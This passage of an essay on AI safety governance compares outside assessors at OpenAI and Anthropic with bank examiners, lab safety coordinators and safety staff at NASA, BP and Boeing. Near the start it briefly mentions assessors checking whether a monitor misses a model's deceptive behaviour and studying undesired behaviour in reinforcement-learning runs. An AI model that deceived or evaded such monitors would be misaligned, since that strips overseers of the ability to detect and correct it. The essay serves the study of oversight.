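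| METR | Undesired behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward | One training run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; it cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

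These projects could uncover serious problems with models, but Mowshowitz points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. In Gomez and colleagues' terms, OpenAI has invited outsiders to audit its models and some of its systems, but not its governance. For example, Apollo might discover that a monitor misses deceptive behaviour, but it is not tasked with checking whether the Safety Advisory Group received an honest summary before a launch.

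Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September. Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance.

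Transluce has one of the strengths of an internal auditor, because the board's Safety and Security Committee will receive its full findings even if OpenAI requests redactions in the public report. Transluce will also publish which requests for access OpenAI refused, and it takes no payment. If the committee reads the full findings carefully, those findings could affect a decision even when the public version is vague.

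Time is another limit. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach spent six days at OpenAI in total. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. An auditor on the permanent staff could have spent months on the same records.

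Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, and admits that the comparison is imperfect. The most important difference is that a bank cannot pick its examiners, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI select their own assessors. A company that can end the arrangement has some influence over even a frank assessor. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that both companies were still seeking strict control over what assessors could publish as late as 5 October, though Anthropic disputes that this describes all its discussions.

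### Why the three lines failed at banks

Banks had examiners and three lines of defence of their own, and many still took disastrous risks or cheated their customers. The UK Parliament set up the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards in 2012, after traders had manipulated an important interest rate. In its 2013 report, *Changing Banking for Good*, the commission concluded that the three lines had given banks a false sense of security. It found that the lines had blurred responsibilities, that much of the work had become box-ticking, and that staff in risk, compliance and audit lacked the standing to challenge the people who brought in the money.

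Arndorfer and Minto reached similar conclusions in a 2015 paper on banks. First-line staff had good reasons to put profit before safety. Second-line staff often worked too closely with them and lacked the skill to question what they did. The quality of internal audit depended on the knowledge of individual auditors. Arndorfer and Minto proposed that supervisors and outside auditors work closely with internal audit as a fourth line. Critics replied that more lines would add complexity and do little to help a bank that already couldn't tell who was responsible.

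Three lines can catch no more problems than one if the second and third rely on the first. Suppose the training team misses 20% of serious problems, and the safety staff and auditors would each miss 20% if they looked for themselves. If the three searches are independent, only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of problems get past all three. But if the safety staff and auditors only read what the training team has written down, they will find none of the problems it missed, and the company will still miss 20%. If the training team also takes less care because two other groups will check its work, and starts to miss 30%, the company is worse off than it was with one line.

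The best protection is therefore for each line to collect some of its own evidence. Biosecurity specialists should run a few tests themselves as well as read the training team's scores, and an auditor should interview the engineer who got a doubtful result.

### Making named managers answer

The commission's main remedy was to make individual managers answer for particular parts of a bank. The resulting senior managers regime began in March 2016. Regulators approve each senior manager. Each manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and the bank keeps a map showing how these responsibilities fit together. If the bank breaks a rule, regulators can penalise the responsible manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove that they had taken such steps, but dropped this requirement before the regime began.

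The regime left the three lines in place. A bank's chief risk officer and head of internal audit are also senior managers under the regime, so each answers for their own part. This partly answers the complaint that responsibility had become blurred, because a manager can no longer as easily claim that a risk was somebody else's.

Evidence that the regime improved banks' conduct is encouraging but weak. When the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two regulators involved, reviewed it in 2020, nearly all the firms that replied to its survey said the regime had improved behaviour, but firms have an obvious reason to tell their regulator this. Almost all banks came under the regime on the same day, while other reforms were changing the industry, so researchers have no good comparison group. The regime also places an administrative burden on firms, which the Treasury proposed to halve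 in July 2025.

Regulators have imposed few penalties. In 2018, they fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. A 2023 case is more relevant to AI developers. The Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620 for not doing enough to make sure that the bank's main supplier was ready for a move to a new computer system in 2018. The move locked many customers out of their accounts. Abarca had a duty to test the supplier's assurances before relying on them.

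The head of the invented company's model programme could be in a similar position if she accepted the contractor's word that a test environment had no internet connection. An AI developer can easily copy the written statements and the map. But a company that writes its own statements can also rewrite them after an accident, and neither the European code nor the American state laws give a regulator power to approve or ban an AI developer's managers. The banking evidence best supports the modest claim that naming managers makes it clearer who has to explain a failure.

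### Building safeguards and judging them

A bank can usually separate the trader who takes a risk from the risk manager who measures it. At an AI developer, safety researchers often do both kinds of work. If a researcher invents a way to train models to refuse dangerous questions, and the company then asks her whether it is good enough for a launch, she has moved from the first line to the second and is judging her own invention.

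Moving the judgement to compliance staff would solve that problem, but they may be unable to tell a good method from a poor one. Banks had the same difficulty when second-line staff could not follow what the traders were doing. Auditors who come from the safety team have the knowledge but may have helped design what they are checking. Gomez and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period for these auditors, which the auditing profession usually sets at a year. In that time, a developer releasing a major model every 110 days would release three more, and some of the auditor's knowledge would go out of date.

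Owning a risk is also harder in an AI company than in a bank. A trader normally knows what he has bought, but a research lead may not know what a new model can do until specialists have tested it. Though she owns the risk, she depends on the people who are supposed to challenge her, and if they find nothing, she has little basis for disagreeing. She can reasonably be held responsible for giving them time, computing power and the right version of the model, but the quality of the test has to be their responsibility.

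Companies with few specialists could have them swap roles with each new model. One biologist would help build the current model's filter, and a colleague who had no part in building it would try to break it and advise on the launch. Each might judge the other's work too leniently, knowing that the other would judge hers next time. For the most dangerous abilities, the developer could ask an outsider to review the work. SecureBio, a nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August Risk Report, but NDTV reports that SecureBio is among the evaluators that need Anthropic's approval to publish.

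## Whether a named specialist gets a policy carried out

A company can give every risk an owner, a challenger and an auditor, and its staff may still leave the work undone. Supporters of line responsibility and of dedicated safety staff disagree about the remedy. The Robens committee thought that a compulsory safety officer could lead other people to act as though they had less responsibility. On that view, an AI developer that appoints a specialist may end up with less safety work. Supporters of dedicated staff expect the reverse, because when safety is nobody's main job, people tend to put it off for whatever is due that week. Safety frameworks are too new to settle the question, but researchers have studied similar appointments in government, personnel management and laboratories for decades.

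### How policies fail after people agree to them

In 1966, an American government agency promised about $23 million for public works in Oakland, California, to create jobs for unemployed residents. Almost everyone involved supported the plan, but years later the agency had spent little of the money and created few jobs. The political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky investigated the failure in *Implementation* (1973) and found no single cause. The programme needed about 70 agreements among people with different priorities and deadlines, and a delay in any of them could hold it up.

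A safety policy can fail even if nobody opposes it, because it may depend on many handovers, such as passing test results to the security team or telling product engineers which questions a filter should block. If a policy depends on 20 handovers and each succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 20 succeed only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). With 70 handovers, the figure is below 3%.

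This calculation assumes that each handover is attempted only once. Elinor Bowen, another political scientist, objected in 1982 that people can try again after a setback. Her objection suggests that a named specialist could help by noticing failed handovers and getting somebody to repeat them. The table assumes that second attempts also succeed 95% of the time.

| What the specialist does | Chance that all 20 handovers succeed |
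|---|---|
| The company has no specialist | 36% |
| She notices half of the failures and has people try again once | 59% |
| She notices every failure and has people try again once | 95% |
| She must approve every handover but does not follow up failures | 13% |

The last figure, 36%, is based on the assumption that 5% of her approvals stall because of delay or oversight, which doubles the number of steps that can go wrong. It leaves out the benefit of refusing something dangerous. Real failures also tend to happen at the same time, for example in the busy week before a launch. That makes 36% too pessimistic, but it also makes a second attempt in the same week less likely to work.

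Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) focuses on the people who carry out policy directly, such as teachers, police officers and welfare workers. They have too many cases, unclear or conflicting goals, and a lot of freedom that managers cannot closely supervise. They cope by rationing their time, sorting people into rough categories and favouring the cases most likely to go well. Lipsky argued that these routines effectively become the policy, whatever the legislators intended.

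The tester at the invented company took a similar shortcut, using written exam questions because they were ready. In practice, the company's biology policy became a policy about exam scores. If a specialist responded by writing a stricter rule but didn't give the tester more time, the tester would probably find a different shortcut. AI developers do have an advantage over welfare offices, because their computers record much of what engineers do and a specialist can compare the records with the policy.

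Pressman, Wildavsky and Lipsky describe organisations that are trying to carry out a policy, but the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that some organisations have reasons not to try very hard. A company may adopt a formal policy because regulators, customers or the public expect one. If following it closely would disrupt the company's main work, managers can keep the policy, let everyday work continue as before and avoid checking whether the two match. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling.

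*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways a policy can fail, drawing on work by Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell. Staff may not do what the policy requires, or they may follow it faithfully but it does little for its stated purpose. Anthropic's early testing had both problems to a small degree. The late round of testing broke the policy, and the weak tests would have given the company too little information about the danger even if they had been on time.

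Bromley and Powell expect the second form to be more common when results are hard to measure, as they are in AI safety. A specialist with a checklist can fairly easily tell that a test was run late, but needs to know the subject to tell that a test is weak. Appointing a specialist can also be part of the decoupling, if a company hires a head of safety mainly to show outsiders that it has one.

### Assigning responsibility at 708 workplaces

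Large-scale evidence about such appointments comes from efforts to increase diversity among managers in American companies. Much as with a safety framework, outsiders press a company to adopt a goal, senior executives announce it, and the managers whose decisions matter have other targets to meet. The company then must choose between appointing somebody to pursue the goal and trying to change how all its managers behave.

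*Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) compared these approaches at 708 private workplaces between 1971 and 2002. Each workplace's annual reports to the federal government showed how many of its managers were white men, white women, Black women and Black men. In telephone interviews, personnel managers said which of seven diversity programmes their workplace had used and when it adopted them. About two-thirds of the workplaces the researchers approached took part, and half of the final sample supplied at least 25 years of data.

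The researchers used a fixed-effects method, which in effect compares each workplace with itself before and after it adopted a programme. Permanent differences between workplaces, such as a founder who always cared about equality, therefore cannot explain the results. The method also accounts for changes that affected every workplace in a given year, and the researchers adjusted for lawsuits, recruitment efforts, the local labour market and many other influences.

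The researchers measured the odds that a manager belonged to each group. If 20 of a company's 100 managers are white women, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. A 10% rise takes the odds to 0.275, which means about 21.6% of managers are white women. The table gives the average change in odds while a programme was in place. A dash means they found no statistically reliable change.

| Programme | White women | Black women | Black men |
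|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action plan, with yearly goals and somebody in charge | +9% | – | +4% |
| Diversity committee drawn from several departments | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Diversity training for managers | – | −7% | – |
| Diversity as part of managers' evaluations | +6% | – | −8% |
| Networking programmes | +8% | – | −9% |
| Mentoring programmes | – | +24% | – |

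Kalev and colleagues describe the plan, the committee and the full-time staff as each making a particular person or group responsible for progress. Committees and full-time staff were the only programmes followed by gains for all three groups. Training and evaluations, which try to change individual managers, had little effect overall and sometimes seemed to backfire.

The absolute gains were small. Committees raised Black women's share of management jobs from about 1.4% to 1.8% at the average workplace that adopted one, and full-time staff raised Black men's share from about 2.1% to 2.4%.

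Assigning responsibility also made some of the other programmes work better. When a workplace combined training with a plan, a committee or full-time staff, white women's odds rose by about 14% more than the separate effects would predict. The extra gain from combining evaluations with one of those three was about 15%. For Black women, the extra gain from combining mentoring with one of the three was about 41%. Even then, none of these other programmes helped every group.

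In this study, evaluating managers on a goal did little unless somebody was also in charge of it. An evaluation happens once a year and covers many topics, while a person in charge can raise the goal whenever it affects a decision. This finding bears on the proposal to make line teams responsible for safety by putting safety goals into managers' performance reviews.

The study gives less support for appointing specialists in particular. Committees did more for women than full-time staff did, and their members came from different departments and levels of management and mostly had other jobs. Kalev and colleagues suggest that committees may work by getting people across a company to take responsibility for the goal. An AI developer could copy this with a committee of research, infrastructure and product managers, supported by a few safety specialists. The results therefore favour naming someone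 to be responsible, but they do not show that this person should come from outside line management.

When federal officials reviewed whether a company was complying with federal rules on equal opportunity, the odds of holding a management job also rose by about 8% for both white women and Black men. Winning a government contract, which brought a company under those rules, did not by itself increase any of the three groups' shares of management jobs. The rules also required contractors to put someone in charge who had "the authority, resources, support of and access to top management" to carry out the programme.

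The researchers did not assign programmes to workplaces at random, so a company might have appointed diversity staff just as it was about to change for other reasons. They tested for this by looking for unusual changes in the two or three years before adoption and repeating the analysis with only the workplaces that eventually adopted each programme. The results barely changed. But an earlier study found that equal opportunity departments did not increase diversity directly, although they expanded recruitment programmes that did.

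A more important weakness for AI companies is that the survey recorded whether a workplace had full-time diversity staff, but not how senior they were or whether anybody listened to them. The 13% and 14% gains are averages that may cover both powerful officers and people with little more than a title, so the study cannot show how much authority an officer needs.

The comparison with AI safety is strongest for routine duties. A diversity officer can count new managers every year and ask a department why nothing has changed. A safety officer can count how many models the company used internally before anybody had tested them, or how often the released version differed from the one tested. But nobody can count the catastrophes that a test prevented. The diversity study is therefore fairly good evidence that a named person helps a company do what its policy requires, but much weaker evidence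 that the required work would reduce the danger.

Kalev and colleagues measured average effects over years, during which a workplace could make hundreds of hiring and promotion decisions, so an officer who failed to influence one could try again with the next. An AI developer makes far fewer launch decisions, and one bad decision could do irreversible harm.

### The coordinators at Eastern University

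Huising and Silbey (2011), in *Governing the gap*, describe much more closely what a person in such a job does all day. From 2001 to 2007, they and a team of researchers observed safety work at a large American research university, which they call Eastern University. It had more than 500 laboratories that used radioactive, biological or chemical materials. In 1999, federal environmental inspectors had recorded more than 3,000 violations there during a five-day visit. The inspectors and the university considered all but one of these minor. The inspectors were more troubled that nobody could show them who was responsible for what.

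The university avoided a fine by promising to build a new management system. Until then, central groups of specialists had looked after safety. The new system made the scientists and their departments responsible for following the rules, while the specialists gave training and advice from a distance. Each department had a coordinator whose job was to inspect laboratories and persuade researchers to correct problems, although some small departments shared a coordinator.

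This was close to what supporters of line responsibility want AI developers to do, and it started badly. The coordinators had worked in laboratories but were not experts in the hazards, and the hazard specialists mostly ignored them. The inspection materials included a question about whether scientists stored chemicals appropriately "when not in use", with no definition of appropriate storage and no explanation of whether a five-minute break counted as not in use.

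Scientists soon asked practical questions that the coordinators could not answer. City rules required clear corridors, for example, but the corridors were full of freezers, bicycles and experiments. A city inspector had recently emptied a whole building until he was satisfied people could get out. The scientists wanted to know how many feet they had to leave clear, but the university's safety specialist judged each corridor from experience and could not give a general number.

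A senior administrator brought the coordinators together so that they could support each other and complain about difficult professors. Within half an hour they had turned to solving problems, and they kept meeting every week for several years. One question was what researchers could pour down a laboratory sink. The specialists gave conflicting answers, so the coordinators also asked scientists, maintenance workers, people at other universities and one coordinator's spouse.

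Many scientists believed that equipment in the basement purified whatever went down the drain, which had once been true of one building. Some buildings from the 1960s also had tanks that neutralised acid, but forty years of renovations had disconnected or removed many of them. When scientists moved to another building, they kept their old habits and taught them to younger colleagues. The specialists had given different advice for different buildings without explaining why, so nobody in the laboratories knew that the advice depended on the plumbing.

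The coordinators persuaded the university to put a sticker above laboratory sinks. It listed 11 kinds of substance that could go down the drain, and researchers had to bottle everything else for collection. The specialists objected that no single rule could suit every laboratory, and the sticker was stricter than some buildings needed. The coordinators accepted this because a simple rule was more likely to produce safe habits everywhere.

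The invented AI company's unfiltered route to its model is a similar problem. A coordinator without deep knowledge of the product or the filter could have found it by asking the product engineers for a list of routes, asking the safeguards team which routes the filter covered, and comparing the two.

Huising and Silbey identify three conditions that made the coordinators' work possible. Outside inspectors were due to return, so the university could not ignore the problem. The coordinators had few fixed duties and could spend weeks investigating a drain. Their managers also let them decide how to work and whom to ask. Many companies would find the last two conditions hard to accept, because cutting an employee with unscheduled time looks like an easy way to save money.

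In the seventh year, the federal environmental agency declared the university compliant and ended its special supervision. Inspectors still found that people sometimes broke rules, but they were satisfied that the university could detect and correct lapses. The university had no record of spills or leaks even before the change, so this does not show that the coordinators prevented accidents. The researchers had deliberately chosen a university with committed leaders and plenty of money, and had no other university to compare it with.

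The coordinators' success depended on habits that the university had not planned and did not fully understand. A few coordinators never joined the group, and some of those left within months. Senior administrators noticed that certain coordinators were very good at the job, but they attributed this to individual talent and overlooked the weekly meetings. An AI developer that copied the job description without the free time or the meetings might get much less from the role.

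### Why researchers listened to one group of specialists

Huising (2015), in *To Hive or to Hold?*, compared the same university's biosafety officers, who oversaw biological materials, with its health physicists, who oversaw radioactive ones. Both groups had the same legal mandate, similar qualifications and 71 laboratories in common, so they had equal formal authority over the same researchers.

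The biosafety officers concentrated on expert advice. They read the scientists' plans and publications, and left waste collection and equipment checks to contractors or the laboratories. They usually visited once a year to inspect and train. The health physicists did the menial work themselves, delivering supplies, collecting waste and checking for contamination at least every two weeks.

When the university reorganised its safety work, researchers repeatedly complained to managers about the biosafety officers' advice but never about the health physicists'. Managers used the complaints to make the biosafety officers write down their methods, which let other people take over much of the oversight, while the health physicists kept control of their work.

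Their frequent visits had taught them things that weren't in any document. One who had worked there for 40 years watched for tense laboratories that were close to a discovery, because researchers under pressure made mistakes. A biosafety officer, by contrast, did not understand how to dispose of a needle contaminated with both blood and radioactive material, a common problem, and gave a student the wrong answer.

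The health physicists also earned goodwill by being useful. At one meeting about moving several laboratories, staff spent 70 minutes learning that they would have to hire contractors to move their biological and chemical materials. A health physicist then explained the plan for the radioactive materials in under five minutes. He said that if the researchers stopped using these materials two days before the move, his group would check, pack and move them.

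At an AI developer, the equivalent of collecting waste might be fixing a broken test script or cleaning up messy results. Somebody who did this regularly for the invented company's training team would probably have seen the doubtful biology score on the 1st, days before the engineer told anyone. A senior safety researcher may still think such work is a poor use of her time.

Huising measured complaints and control over work, not accidents, so the health physicists may have been more popular without making the laboratories any safer. Researchers might also complain less about a specialist who overlooks small violations. That does not seem to fully explain the health physicists' popularity, because they corrected mistakes, often on the spot, and some researchers openly called them a nuisance.

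Good relationships are not always enough when the person breaking the rules is powerful. Huising and Silbey (2013), in *Constructing consequences for non compliance in academic laboratories*, describe how safety managers struggled to impose consequences on professors for violations. Professors have high status, and outsiders find it hard to understand what goes on in their laboratories. Leading AI researchers also have high status and do work that outsiders find hard to understand, and competitors would be glad to hire them.

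### Responsible-AI staff without authority

Technology companies had assigned people to prevent harm from AI before the first safety frameworks appeared. Most worked on unfair treatment, privacy or transparency, under titles such as "responsible AI" or "AI ethics". Two interview studies record what happened when companies gave such staff a goal but little power.

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019. More than half worked on their projects alone, and 11 did the work voluntarily, on top of their official jobs. Several companies created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models about to go into use. Volunteers often struggled to get credit for this work in their performance evaluations.

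Few of the organisations had made clear who was responsible. One person said that new concerns tended to prompt the question "Whose job is this?" Several thought that colleagues listened to them only because they were senior. Others relied on personal contacts to get information or get problems fixed, so a concern could be dropped if the person raising it was junior or new.

Rakova and colleagues presented their early results at a workshop and asked 13 small groups to design something better. Several groups wanted people at many levels, from ordinary employees to the board, to be able to stop an unsuitable AI system without being overruled. But the participants had chosen to attend a workshop on responsible AI, and nobody there had to weigh such a power against a product deadline. If many people could each block a model, the company would also need a long series of agreements, as in the Oakland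 programme, which failed for that reason.

Ali and colleagues conducted 25 interviews, mostly with current or former responsible-AI staff at technology companies. Product teams usually welcomed these staff members' ideas in principle. Ideas that needed time or money met difficulty, because product managers controlled both and had launch dates to meet. Teams often asked for advice only after they had trained a model, when changing it was expensive.

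The ethics workers lacked authority, so they relied on persuasion. One avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and told teams she could help them make a better product. Another found out who had influence in a team before presenting results. These methods sometimes worked, but the outcome depended on personalities. Ethics workers focused on interested teams and sometimes gave up on indifferent ones, which may have needed the most help.

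The companies' measures of success made it harder for ethics workers to persuade others. One former intern had to show that a harm would cost his company more money than preventing it, and he never saw evidence strong enough to do so. He also had three managers in three months. Such frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that ethics workers depended on and made it harder for them to learn what colleagues had already tried.

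Speaking up was risky for the individuals, who were named to take the blame but given little control. One man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to have to tell colleagues to cancel a launch and lacked the seniority or protection to do so safely. Several interviewees thought people from minority groups faced greater pressure.

Both studies relied partly on participants to suggest others, so their samples may not be typical. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, many of whom refused because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Those who agreed may have been unusually frustrated, but the most restrictive companies may have kept their employees from talking at all.

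The two studies are now mainly useful as history. Engineers used to ask ethics workers what score counted as fair and often got no clear answer, whereas a safety framework gives staff a threshold to cite. California law now gives some frameworks legal force and protects staff who report serious danger. However, staff still have to deal with launch dates and reorganisations. Little research has been published on how today's safety staff get their work done, though METR's team at Anthropic could help to provide more.

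### When an appointment helps

The biosafety officers had authority but were rarely in the laboratories, and researchers resisted their advice. Many of the ethics workers spent their days with product teams but could not make them delay anything. The health physicists had a legal mandate and worked regularly with researchers, and they got the most cooperation. These were different organisations with different risks, so the pattern is suggestive at best. But it fits the research on privacy officers, in which the leading companies combined a powerful officer with trained staff in every business unit.

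At the invented company, the specialist would have enough authority if they had the right to hear about a doubtful score on the day it appears, order another test, and take a dispute to the chief executive without asking the head of the programme. These rights would matter more than a general duty to "oversee" safety, because a busy manager can agree with that duty and still put off every request that follows from it.

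Senior people can win such disputes, but they seldom have weeks to spare for tracing a problem to its source. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, for instance, has also been its chief science officer. A company that appoints someone that senior needs to give the daily follow-up to a deputy with few other duties. The part-time diversity committees are a partial counterexample, but their members had months to influence many small decisions, while a safety specialist may have three weeks to influence one launch.

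Appointing a specialist is also more likely to change everyday work if someone outside the company will check the results. The specialist can use an expected inspection to argue for work that would otherwise be postponed. Management became more diverse after federal reviews but not after government contracts alone, and Eastern University's coordinators knew that inspectors would return. AI developers now face the prospect of similar outside checks in the European Union.

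The Robens committee's worry still has some basis, since Ali and colleagues found that some product teams treated ethics as somebody else's problem and tried to hand over all the work, even when only the product team understood the model. The diversity study suggests that appointing a specialist can help despite this, because managers' decisions improved on average after a company appointed full-time staff. A developer can reduce the danger by writing down what the specialist will not do. At the invented company, the specialist might check that the filter covers every route to the model, while product engineers remain responsible for listing the routes and installing the filter.

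Good relations with a line team can also discourage a specialist from keeping records. One of Eastern's health physicists said that when he found a problem in a laboratory, he fixed it. Nobody complained, and no record remained. That preserved the researchers' trust and probably made the laboratory safer in the short term. But if a safety specialist at an AI developer fixes a gap in one product's filter without recording it, another team may release a product with the same gap. She needs to record the problem even when doing so embarrasses the people whose cooperation she depends on.

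## Whether safety staff must be independent of the teams they check

Safety specialists will find it easier to record a colleague's mistake if that colleague has no influence over their pay, but they will hear about fewer mistakes the further they work from the team. Supporters of dedicated safety staff tend to worry about colleagues' influence, while supporters of line responsibility tend to worry about mistakes going unnoticed. Official inquiries into disasters at NASA, BP and Boeing, which all had people in charge of safety before their accidents, provide detailed evidence on both problems.

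Independence has four parts:

- Reporting line: safety staff do not answer to the managers whose work they check.
- Budget: those managers do not control the safety staff's money, pay or equipment.
- Information: safety staff can get the facts for themselves and have the means to analyse them.
- Power to stop work: safety staff can halt a project or withhold an approval that it needs.

An organisation can grant one of these without the others. At the invented company, the head of biosecurity might look independent on the organisation chart because she reports to the chief executive, but still depend on the head of the model programme for computing time and the latest copy of the model.

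### NASA

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke up on its way home, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

NASA made programme managers responsible for safety, while an office at headquarters set policy and monitored them. The shuttle programme's manager had one safety staff member. The programme bought all other safety services from safety offices at NASA's space centres, so it paid the people who checked it and decided how much checking to buy. One official at the Johnson Space Center represented the centre, the programme and headquarters. Before each launch, he organised a safety review for headquarters that covered his own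 work.

Engineers knew about the foam within days. A team set up to assess the damage asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but programme managers refused. The team then had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the pictures that could have shown it. It estimated the damage with a computer model, but the foam was about 400 times larger than the debris the model was designed to handle. The engineers who ran the model had recently taken over from a more experienced group in California. The team's first briefing took 40 minutes, but its findings took up only three minutes when they were passed up to the managers in charge of the mission.

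Safety staff belonged to all three groups that discussed the foam but said very little. The investigators blamed this on their lack of resources and expertise independent of the programme. A safety officer who disagreed had to win an argument in a meeting where the other side "almost always has more information and analytic capability". Headquarters safety staff also signed the certificate for each launch, but they could not do the detailed analysis needed to justify refusing.

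The programme also controlled how people classified problems. Foam had been hitting shuttles for 22 years, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance issue. NASA's main database of problems included a foam strike only if somebody had declared it an "in-flight anomaly", which hid how often strikes happened. The invented company must similarly decide how to classify its one high biology score, and whoever can call it noise has considerable power over the launch, even without a formal vote.

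Reviewers had repeatedly warned NASA that its safety staff were not independent enough. After the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, a presidential commission recommended a safety office with direct authority throughout the agency and independence from its programmes. NASA created the office but did not give its head that authority, and safety work still depended on other parts of the agency for funding. In 1990, congressional auditors found that safety offices at the space centres got most of their money from the activities they oversaw. Reviews in 1999 and 2002 again found a lack of independence.

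The Columbia investigators recommended giving NASA's headquarters safety office its own money and direct command of the shuttle's safety staff. They also wanted a separate technical authority, funded by headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. It would set technical standards, decide what counted as an anomaly and confirm that a shuttle was ready to launch. Only this authority could grant waivers, which let a shuttle fly without meeting a standard. At the time, NASA had 3,233 waivers for parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle and its crew, and more than a third had not been reviewed in ten years. The aviation journalist Warwick quotes Stephen Turcotte, one of the investigators, as saying that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins".

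The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that separating system safety specialists from mainstream engineering had also caused problems at NASA, because it left them with too little power to influence the shuttle's design. From 1996, NASA handed much of the daily safety work to a contractor and monitored it through reviews and statistics. The agency lost experienced engineers and came to rely on the contractor to find problems. By 2003, NASA's safety staff depended too much on the shuttle programme for money and knew too little about its engineering.

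The shuttle flew 22 more times before it retired in 2011, without losing another crew. This is weak evidence that the later reforms worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights, and at that rate it would have had about a 68% chance of completing 22 flights safely even if it had changed nothing.

### BP

An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005 killed 15 people and injured 180. At the urging of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, BP set up and paid for an outside panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) examined safety at all five of the company's American refineries. The Chemical Safety Board notes that BP did not ask the panel to find the explosion's root causes.

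According to CBS News, the panel found that BP had greatly reduced personal injuries, such as those from falls, and mistakenly took this as a sign that it was also controlling the risk of fires, explosions and leaks. Even a safety chief with the power to shut a refinery would have had little reason to use it if the main figures he saw kept improving. The panel recommended that an independent monitor report to BP's directors for five years. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board wanted BP to add a director who understood the risk of such accidents and to measure that risk better.

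BP appointed a new safety chief after Texas City. In April 2010, three years after BP received the Baker panel's advice, its Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out and destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killing 11 people. Hours earlier, a pressure test had indicated that the well was not sealed, but the people in charge on the rig accepted a mistaken explanation for the readings. An MIT Sloan teaching case (2024) describes several key decisions about closing the well as trade-offs between time, money and safety. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) lists organisational learning among the accident's key issues.

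Bob Dudley, BP's incoming chief executive, removed the head of exploration and production, whose division was responsible for the well. He also created a central safety and operational risk function under Mark Bly, BP's existing head of safety and operations. Bly reported directly to Dudley. EHS Today's *BP Creates New Safety and Risk Division* reports that the function could intervene in any of BP's technical activities, placed experts in the operating units, and audited whether units met common standards.

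A BP spokesman told Claims Journal (2010) that Bly would have a stronger role than earlier safety chiefs because his representatives in each business unit could intervene. This suggests that BP thought its earlier chiefs had lacked people on site who could intervene for them. Under the new design, an expert could work beside the drillers but report separately to Bly. However, Bly's function would also audit projects in which it had intervened. BP announced the design only five months after the blowout, so the announcement is evidence of what the company thought had gone wrong, not that the remedy worked.

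### Boeing

Boeing's case is especially useful because the company changed who its safety staff reported to, and reviewers later examined the results. Two of its new 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, faulty data from one sensor led an automatic system called MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies American aircraft as safe, but it had delegated much of that work to Boeing employees acting as its representatives. They could withhold approvals that an aircraft needed, so they formally had considerable power to stop work. Until their reporting lines changed, they reported to managers in the aircraft programme they were checking, according to Insurance Journal (2019).

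Majority staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated the crashes for 18 months. Their report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), attributes the crashes to mistaken technical assumptions, a lack of openness by Boeing's managers and very poor oversight by the FAA. It also finds that the programme's chief engineer approved MCAS without fully understanding it, which shows that line managers responsible for safety may not know enough to exercise that responsibility.

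Some of the representatives noticed problems. According to Business Jet Traveler, the committee found that one raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but did not pass them to the FAA, and that Boeing did not change the design enough to address them. Boeing also withheld the fact that its test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to an MCAS failure in a simulator, although federal guidelines assume pilots respond within four. The rules did not require Boeing to share this. The FAA had the power to stop the aircraft but lacked facts that people at Boeing knew.

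In September 2019, Boeing (2019) announced that its directors had recommended that engineers throughout the company report to the chief engineer. FlightGlobal confirmed that until then they had reported to the heads of separate business units. The FAA's representatives would report to a new safety organisation. Days later, Boeing (2019) named Beth Pasztor head of that organisation and said she would report jointly to the chief engineer and a safety committee of the board of directors. Pasztor had already been in charge of the representatives while working in the commercial aircraft division. Because Boeing changed whom she reported to but kept her in charge, the case is a fairly good test of what a new reporting line can do.

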